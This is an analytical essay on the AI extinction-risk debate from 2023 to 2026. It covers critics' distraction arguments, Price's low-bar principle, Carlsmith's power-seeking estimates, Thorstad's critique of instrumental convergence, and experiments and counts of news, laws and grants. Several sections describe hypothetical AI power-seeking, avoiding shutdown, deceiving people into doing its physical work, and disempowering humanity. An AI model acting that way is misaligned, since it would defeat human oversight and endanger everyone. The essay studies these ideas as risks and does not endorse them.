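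Critics made two different claims about how the warnings affected regulation. *Nature* argued that they weakened the case for it, which does not fit a letter calling for new regulators, independent audits and legal liability. The claim that companies use the warnings to get the rules they want is stronger. If a government required a safety licence that cost $10 million, a company worth billions could easily pay, but a new competitor might not be able to, so the rule would protect the established company even if it also made AI safer.

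Critics also asked why people who feared extinction were still building AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once. The Future of Life Institute suggested that companies might welcome a pause but keep going because they fear their rivals. This is possible, but a company head who signed a warning only for the publicity would also keep going, so we can't infer the motive from the behaviour.

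The claim that other voices were left out has the best evidence. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) summarised an open letter that more than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and other organisations signed before the Bletchley summit. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" at which companies were helping to shape rules for their own products, while people who had lost jobs or been refused loans because of software had almost no say. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, the organisers limited the summit to 100 guests and blamed the size of the venue. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nevertheless described the discussion as "broad and inclusive".

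But even a very narrow guest list would not reduce the risk of extinction. Workers have as much to lose from extinction as chief executives do, so the complaint is a reason to invite more of them to the discussion. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk partly agreed with the critics. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the attention to the most advanced systems but said it "must not detract" from work on the harms that existing systems do to vulnerable communities.

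### Would a superintelligence need people?

Most of these critics said little about how likely extinction was. An exception was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by the neuroscientist and computer scientist Blake Richards and three co-authors, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. The essay allowed that superintelligence might be possible and asked how it would wipe people out.

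They first questioned the idea, similar to Price's comparison with the gorillas, that more intelligent species naturally destroy less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them surely more intelligent than plants. The example shows that intelligence does not decide such events. It also supports the founders' point that a species can destroy others without hating them, since the plants did so just by growing.

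Richards and his co-authors then argued that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting it, or by changing its environment, and that AI was doing none of these. AI depends on people who mine metals, run power stations, make chips and build data centres. They thought a superintelligence would understand this and protect people, as people should protect the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from the mines to the repair of undersea cables. Reaching that point would take a long time because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

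This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover, because a machine that killed everyone while people still ran the power stations would soon lose its electricity. The argument is weaker against the slower dangers, for three reasons.

The argument assumes that the machine plans for its own future. People often destroy things they depend on, as fishing fleets did when they caught so many cod off Newfoundland that the stock collapsed. A program with a badly chosen short-term goal could do the same.

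A machine could also depend on people without leaving them free. Farmers depend on their cows and keep them alive, but the cows have no say in how the farm is run. A future in which people survived only to maintain data centres would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost control.

Finally, companies are trying to reduce their dependence on human workers. A mine owner who replaces workers with robots is trying to save on wages and may not think of this as removing a protection against AI. The checkpoints will help only if someone is watching the whole economy and has the power to stop a profitable change.

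Richards and his co-authors also considered whether a superintelligence might trick people into doing its physical work. They recommended tackling existing scams and manipulation. That is worth doing in any case, but training people to recognise fraudulent emails may not protect them from a system that is much better at deception.

### Price's low bar

Price and Matthew Connolly responded in a letter to *Nature* that October, and Price then responded at greater length in his paper on the low-bar principle. He was particularly critical of *Nature* because scientists and politicians take its opinions seriously.

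Price's main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, the elastic seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers overruled their engineers, and the launch went ahead.

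NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of 1 disaster in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the actual risk at about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost two in 135 flights.

Price then considered the consequences of being wrong, using an argument by the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms keep many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack could kill him. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go, because punishing an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly dismissing a warning of extinction could lead to everyone's death, so Price thought people who want to set such warnings aside need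 much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate them. He thought *Nature* lacked that evidence and called its dismissal "little short of reckless".

Price admitted that the comparison with *Challenger* was imperfect. Boisjoly had helped to design the part he was worried about, but nobody has yet designed a superintelligence. Waiting for warmer weather would also have done NASA little harm, whereas the critics thought that warnings of extinction were harming people who were already suffering. A hospital that keeps every patient with chest pain may run out of beds, and Price did not estimate the comparable harm from false alarms about AI.

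Price used airline safety to suggest a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If about three of these end in a serious accident, the risk is about 1 in 12 million per flight, which he rounded to 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying the probability of extinction by the world's 8 billion people gives the expected number of deaths. This is an average, since extinction would kill everyone if it happened and nobody if it didn't.

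| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Compared with Price's bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | At the bar |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 times higher |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100,000 times higher |

The middle row shows the risk that NASA's managers said they were aiming for. Winfield's chain of five "ifs" gives the same figure if each has a probability of 0.1. Someone that sceptical about every step would still put the risk 100 times above Price's threshold and, on his principle, should not ignore it.

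The comparison with aviation understates how safe AI needs to be. People accept 1 accident in 10 million flights because each accident kills at most a few hundred people, and even that rate means several accidents a year. If companies released 100 powerful models a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of ending humanity, the total risk would be about 1 in 100,000 every year. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to apply to all the models together.

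### Pascal's mugging

A rule that takes tiny probabilities seriously is easy to exploit. In a story philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You put the chance that he is honest at one in a trillion, so he promises you two trillion times what is in the wallet. The expected payoff is now twice what you would give up, so under the rule you should hand it over. He can offset any smaller chance you name by promising more.

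Richards and his co-authors made a similar objection. They compared the extinction warnings to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a disaster would be infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it more important than every ordinary problem.

This works only if the stakes have no limit. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion danger amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which is reasonable to ignore. The difficulty returns if we also count the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because then even very small probabilities produce huge expected losses.

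Price accepted that the objection was reasonable but thought it irrelevant to AI, because "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny". This is a good answer if those probabilities are right, since we don't need a threshold as low as 1 in 10 million to take a 1% chance of extinction seriously. The dispute is then about where the 1% comes from.

### Where the probabilities come from

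The only evidence Price cited for these probabilities was a 2021 survey of people working on long-term risks from AI, which Rob Bensinger posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. People tend to choose that work because they already think the risk is high, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. When AI Impacts put a similar question to a much larger group of AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5%. That group is less biased, but its members are experts in building AI, and few of them have studied how a civilisation might end.

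The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith showed how he reached his estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Like Winfield, he divided the disaster into steps, estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities. He got about 5% by 2070 and raised this a year later to more than 10%, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists their estimates, including those of the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University.

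| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents that plan and act | 65% | 30% | 75% |
| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Some dangerous agents seek power and do great harm | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| This grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
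| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **0.00002%** |

Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build such agents. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from the third and fifth steps, on whether safe agents are much harder to build and whether a failure would spread to all of humanity. At the other extreme, Nate Soares of MIRI put the total above 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's figure. When informed people who have read the same report disagree this much, the average of their answers is a poor guide to the true risk.

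Even Thorstad's estimate works out at 1 in 5 million, twice Price's threshold. If such a determined sceptic's estimate is still above the threshold, the threshold will hardly ever rule out anything that experts take seriously. It is also doubtful whether anyone can distinguish 1 in 5 million from 1 in 50 million on such an unfamiliar subject.

### Thorstad on the argument behind the numbers

Thorstad (2026) later explained in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* why he thought the third and fourth steps were weak. He examined the idea that a machine with almost any goal will seek power, because money, resources and staying switched on are useful for almost everything. He accepted that power is useful but denied that this is enough. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he wrote, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other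 people and the law. He argued that to show AI threatens humanity, one has to show that machines would want power so much that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it.

One common argument for this is that developers often give machines the wrong goal. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It suggested sensible research, and when he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused because the aim was to reduce suffering.

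This shows that a program need not interpret an instruction as literally as Russell's machine does, but it is much weaker evidence of what a program would do if it were running the research itself. Thorstad pointed out the terrible option in his question, and giving the right answer in a conversation is easier than noticing the problem in the middle of a long task. He also acknowledged that a machine that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them.

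Another argument is mathematical. Suppose a machine can end up in one of four permanent states, one of which is being switched off. Of the 24 ways to rank the four from best to worst, 6 put being switched off first, so a machine with a randomly chosen ranking would prefer to stay on three times out of four. With 100 possible states, it would prefer to stay on 99 times out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021.

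Thorstad replied that training does not choose goals at random. Most of the things a passer-by could do to an old woman crossing the road would hurt her, but that does not make a well-brought-up passer-by likely to do one of them. He also imagined replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep for ever. If Dreamland has enough states, the same mathematics shows that most goals favour going there. Engineers could then make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If a clever machine would instead see Dreamland as another way of being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

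Thorstad is right that researchers can learn little from these theorems about the machines people actually train. But refuting an argument for a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. Training may still produce harmful goals for some other reason, and researchers must test real systems to find out.

### Attention and a share of attention

Price and Thorstad put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Price wanted strong evidence before anyone dismisses the risk. Thorstad pointed to the Bletchley summit and to the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute had received, and wanted a "correspondingly strong argument" for that level of concern. Both demands are reasonable, because investigating a risk requires less evidence than making it one of the world's main priorities.

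Asteroids are a good example, although Richards and his co-authors used them to argue for the other side. They pointed out that a large asteroid could end humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing it. But governments do pay astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids. The risk meets Price's standard and gets a small share of public money. Richards and his co-authors did not object to treating AI the same way. They wanted some research on extinction to continue and objected only to making it a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

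The low-bar principle does not determine how large the share should be, because that also depends on how much good the money would do. Suppose a research programme would cut a 1% risk of extinction to 0.9999%. That one-in-a-million reduction would save 8,000 lives on average. If the same money would certainly save 20,000 people from malaria, it is better spent on malaria, even though the expected death toll from AI is 80 million. If the research would reduce the risk by ten times as much, it would save 80,000 lives on average and be the better choice. In 2023 nobody knew which estimate of the reduction was closer to the truth.

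Supporters of work on existential risk often also count the lives of future generations, which makes the benefit of reducing the risk look far larger. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), Thorstad questioned the usual assumption that a higher risk strengthens this argument. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century raises the average to five. If the chance is only 1% per century, the average rises from 99 centuries to 100. Either way, the gain is only one century, because the later risks remain.

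The result depends on the risk staying the same for ever. If AI is dangerous only until people learn to control it, getting through this century safely could secure a very long future, and preventing extinction now would be worth far more. People whose argument relies on future generations therefore need to show both that the danger is high today and that it will pass.

Richards and his co-authors also claimed that prioritizing extinction may weaken work on present harms but that "the converse is not true". If attention is limited, as they said, then work on present harms must also leave less of it for studying extinction.

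Governments soon shifted their attention again, this time away from existential risk, at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The article supported this shift for the time being, because money was short and other AI risks were more urgent, but described it as crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat.

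## Testing whether extinction talk distracts, 2023 to 2026

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. In 2023 both sides mostly asserted their answer. Over the next three years researchers stated the argument more carefully, tested it in experiments, and counted news stories and laws.

### The argument as premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and the *Nature* editorial, and set it out in steps:

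1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist one day.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
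3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They agreed that investment had risen, with funding for generative AI growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they thought ChatGPT explained the rise better than the warnings did, and that some of the money could go towards fixing present harms. Executives were prominent among the signatories, but many academics and campaigners had signed the same warnings. Powerful companies dominate policy debates in other industries too, and tobacco and energy firms did so while playing down their risks.

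Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills in 2024 on deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings, but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job loss. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was "largely unsupported".

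One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the institute had a stake in the answer. Their reasoning is also weak in places. The lack of evidence that the warnings raised investment doesn't show that they had no such effect. Google's apology shows that a company will respond to a scandal already in the news, but it doesn't show what the company's lobbyists discuss in private.

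The California example is weaker than it looks, because legislators had to spend time passing the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom could veto it, and critics say the warnings take up legislators' time. Newsom also objected that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which is close to the critics' own complaint.

Swoboda and colleagues admitted that there could be "some" distraction. Removing racist and abusive text from training data, for example, might greatly reduce bias but do very little about a superintelligence, so a laboratory with one spare team has to choose. Read literally, this admission concedes the conclusion of the distraction argument, which is only that talk of extinction distracts. The remaining dispute is about how much it distracts, and settling that requires measurement.

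### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The best measurements come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not present a convenient result as the one they had predicted.

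The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about the existential risks of AI, another read five about its near-term harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

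Participants then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question combined two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions. If the distraction argument is right about ordinary readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate near-term harms lower than people who have read nothing.

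The table gives the difference that the existential-risk headlines made.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause near-term harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
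| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of near-term harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of near-term harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at that threshold three or four would pass by luck alone. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

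The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In most comparisons they also made people slightly more worried about near-term harms, although only the Study 1 result was statistically significant.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the distraction argument predicts. This is equivalent to 42 in every 100 participants lowering their rating by one point. Its adjusted p-value only just misses the threshold, which is not enough reason to dismiss it. A better reason to doubt it is that Study 3 asked more people the same question and found a small rise. The published figures imply that the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect among Americans is unlikely. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could not have detected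 an effect limited to British readers.

All groups thought AI was more capable of causing near-term harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because the end of humanity would be far worse than biased software. A scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to record that difference, so the impact ratings may be a crude measure of what people think.

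### From readers to institutions

Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination or misinformation. But critics such as Crawford were making a broader claim about the effects of years of coverage, and the study's participants saw five headlines once.

The experiment also doesn't account for how extinction stories can displace other coverage. The comparison group read no headlines at all, but newspapers have limited space, and an editor who runs an article about extinction may drop one about faulty hospital software. Readers would then not hear about the fault and couldn't worry about it, even if they responded to the extinction story exactly as the participants did.

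People can also rate both dangers 9 out of 10, so ratings don't show how they would choose between them, as a foundation must when it divides a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and used a petition for responsible AI development as another measure, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result similarly. It treats the experiments as evidence that extinction talk does not distract individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) also argues that stories about AI risk constrain what governments decide to do, a claim that a survey of the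 public cannot test.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has changed his mind about both kinds of distraction. After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said that he had been wrong about the argument and had thought so for more than a year. He thought that groups lobbying on safety and groups lobbying on ethics had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

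### A warning from the House of Lords

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and advised the government not to let them distract it from more immediate priorities. The committee thought the government, which had held the Bletchley summit three months before the report, had recently "pivoted too far" towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety.

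The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, but it offered little evidence for the claim about distraction. It cited oral evidence from one lawyer, Arnav Joshi of Clifford Chance, and a submission from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Another company said in its submission that the concerns were also distracting people from the opportunities of language models. The committee did not count how many officials worked on each problem or how much the government spent on it.

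It considered an existential catastrophe from AI almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten, though it accepted a remote chance in the longer term. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to put other problems first, whether or not the warnings have distracted anyone so far.

The committee wanted the government to do more about bias and disinformation, but also to help British companies with computing power and skills. Crawford had used the same argument to call for closer scrutiny of companies, while an investor in AI may hope that less talk of catastrophe will lead to lighter regulation. The committee still asked for mandatory safety tests of the most powerful models and a set of warning signs to watch for before a catastrophe, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage.

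### What people searched for and what newspapers printed

Swoboda and colleagues relied on a 2023 comparison of Google searches, a rough measure of public curiosity, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown after that spring's warnings. The comparison also adjusted for searches about AI as a whole, to try to separate the effect of the warnings from general excitement about AI. After that adjustment, more interest in existential risk went with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. There was little or no effect on most other topics.

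This is weak evidence, because the calculation works only if nothing else, such as a new film or a scandal at an AI company, affected both kinds of search at once. Most people who search for copyright are also not thinking about AI. One of the larger increases was in searches for Emily Bender, who had publicly attacked the pause letter. The dispute may have brought the letter's critics new readers, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings simply drew attention away from them.

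Newspapers are a better place to check whether one subject crowds out another. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers found 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or danger from AI, and they sorted these by subject, allowing more than one subject per article.

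| Subject | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Economic risks, such as job loss | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Discrimination appeared in almost twice as many articles as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%), and mentions were more common in Europe and the Middle East than elsewhere. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise found that journalists concentrate on tangible harms to society, and that misinformation is more prominent in the news than in the research literature.

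These figures make it hard to claim that extinction dominated the news in general. But they average nearly three years of coverage, so they could hide a few weeks in the summer of 2023 when it did. The count also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a short item inside the paper.

The data also have problems. Allaham and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the articles. They checked 1,060 of its summaries by hand and found that it had put about 15% in a clearly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from reading most of the articles they had found. If newspapers with paywalls cover extinction more than free ones, the true share is higher than 7.2%.

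### Laws on bias and laws on catastrophe

Congress has passed little on AI, so most of the US legislative record comes from the states. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) examined 210 state bills from 2025 that could affect private companies. About 12% dealt mainly with automated systems that make important decisions about people, 10% with employment and 9% with health. About 5% dealt with AI safety, and about 3% with frontier or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems. State legislators were proposing far more bills on near-term harms than on catastrophe.

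The laws that states passed are less reassuring. In 2024 Colorado enacted a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. No state passed a similar law in 2025, and in 2026 Colorado cut its own law back heavily. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

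Laws on catastrophic risk advanced over the same period. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess the worst risks and report serious incidents. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones.

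The decline of the bias laws has better explanations than distraction, even though protection from bias shrank while protection from catastrophe grew, as the distraction argument would predict. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups fought the bias laws, warning that they would stifle innovation and resemble European regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws that the federal government considered too burdensome, and Brennen thinks this pressure may have influenced what states passed. Neither explanation involves extinction, and the Trump administration also opposed state laws on frontier models.

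Colorado is not one of the three states with a catastrophic-risk law, so its legislators did not trade one law for the other. If another subject did displace bias on the agenda, it was more likely to be chatbots than extinction. States had passed 109 AI laws in 2026 by July, including 14 on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner and have raised fears for children's safety. At least six more limited how health insurers use AI. Legislators were still dealing with near-term harms, but more narrowly than before, which leaves people unfairly rejected by hiring software with less protection than Colorado had promised.

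Extinction talk could still distract legislators in a subtler way. A law on frontier models applies to a handful of very large companies, but a law on discrimination applies to every employer and bank that uses the software, so it draws much more opposition. A legislator who wants to be seen doing something about AI may choose the frontier-model law because it is easier to pass, and then move on. Interviews with the bills' sponsors, or a record of which bills they dropped, could show whether this happened.

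These laws also cover disasters far smaller than extinction. They typically apply to a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. An AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant would qualify, and most people who worry about near-term harms would want to prevent that too.

### Grants

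If the 2023 warnings of existential risk drew money away from work on AI's present harms, organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League should have found it harder to raise funds afterwards. At first they did not. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

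In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, according to Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants*. For comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances, allocated about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

That comparison overstates the ethics side's relative funding, because it sets ten foundations against one fund and leaves out other large sums, such as the Future of Life Institute's $600 million. Each side's total depends on which donors one includes and how one classifies grants that could serve both purposes, such as those for inspecting AI systems.

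Growth in funding does not rule out distraction either. After ChatGPT, foundations wanted to spend more on everything to do with AI, and they might have given the League even more without the extinction warnings. But the grants contradict the bleakest version of the argument, in which funding for work on present harms disappears.

### Messages that move people

Campaigners have also tested whether extinction talk could mobilise people. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the think tank wrote with two campaign organisations, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

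The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. A father can picture his daughter confiding in a chatbot at midnight more easily than he can picture the end of humanity or know what he could do about it.

If extinction is the weakest message, it is unlikely to be drawing many volunteers away from campaigns against biased software. The paper recommends that campaigners talk about everyday concerns, which would put attention on present harms first, and use the resulting public pressure to win rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

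*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a quite different response from 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% of those who responded thought the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

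These people had chosen to attend and were already very worried, so the result can't be extended to the public. One author of the paper also works at MIRI, which campaigns on this risk. But ministers, officials and foundation directors usually hear about AI at events like this one, from experts who have an hour to make their case. Extinction talk could therefore have little effect on the public and still change what governments do, and the experiments on the public wouldn't detect that effect.

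### A study of legislators' time

Researchers could test this on legislators directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports 2022 and 2023 surveys of American local officials, which suggests that officials will answer researchers' questions about AI. A simple experiment would randomly give each official a briefing on extinction, biased software or an unrelated topic. Each would then divide a fixed budget between several AI problems and a few ordinary ones, such as roads. A fixed budget makes people give something up, which a rating does not, and including roads would show whether the money for extinction risk came from other AI problems or from elsewhere.

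This would still measure an exercise rather than real decisions. A more ambitious study would offer the briefings to legislative committees and count the hours they spent on each subject over the following year. For comparison, it would need committees that did not get the extinction briefing, because time spent on AI is rising everywhere.

Suppose both groups of committees had been spending 10 hours a year on near-term harms. The next year, those that heard about extinction spend 14 hours on them and the others spend 16. The briefing led the first group to spend two hours less on near-term harms than it otherwise would have. Without the second group, the first group's four-hour rise would look like evidence that there had been no distraction. Most of the existing evidence on searches, laws and grants has no such comparison group.

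An effect of that size would be hard to detect. The American states have 99 legislative chambers in total. If one committee from each took part, and hours typically varied by about 8 between committees, a one-year study would reliably detect a difference of about 4.5 hours but would usually miss one of 2. Running the study for four years would roughly halve the smallest difference it could reliably detect, if each year's results were independent.

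Foundations publish many of their grants, so researchers could begin with existing records. They could compare foundations that began funding work on extinction risk in 2023 with similar ones that did not, and check whether the first group's grants for work on present harms then grew more slowly. The two groups would differ in other ways, since a foundation that takes up extinction risk may already have been losing interest in discrimination. Comparing the two groups' grants before 2023 would help show whether this was so.

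## What social scientists found in existential-risk research, 2021 to 2026

Experiments on readers and counts of laws measure how warnings of extinction affect the people who hear them. Several scholars instead studied the people who issue the warnings, examining what they value, how they reach their conclusions and what they leave out. Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field.

### Cremer and Kemp on contested values

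In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp worked at the Centre in Cambridge. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, called the study of global catastrophes "vital" but thought that existing approaches to it were not good enough. They named the most influential one the techno-utopian approach, and said it combined three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism.** It is good to explore ways of living beyond human biology, such as far longer lives or minds that run on computers.
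- **Total utilitarianism.** The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, so adding happy people is good whoever they are and whenever they live.
- **Strong longtermism.** In some situations, people may have a duty to choose whatever is best for the far future.

These beliefs greatly change the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average if only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, but about 10 million if future people are counted as well.

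The same values appear in the field's definitions. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens early extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He counted a failure to reach technological maturity as such a loss. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would then belong in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Toby Ord's definition refers only to humanity's "longterm potential", and he suggests making the world safe first and deciding afterwards what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without some idea of what it is.

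Readers can't judge whether a probability is too high without knowing which outcomes it covers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. Journalists repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and permanent dictatorship. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study the likelihood of extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are good.

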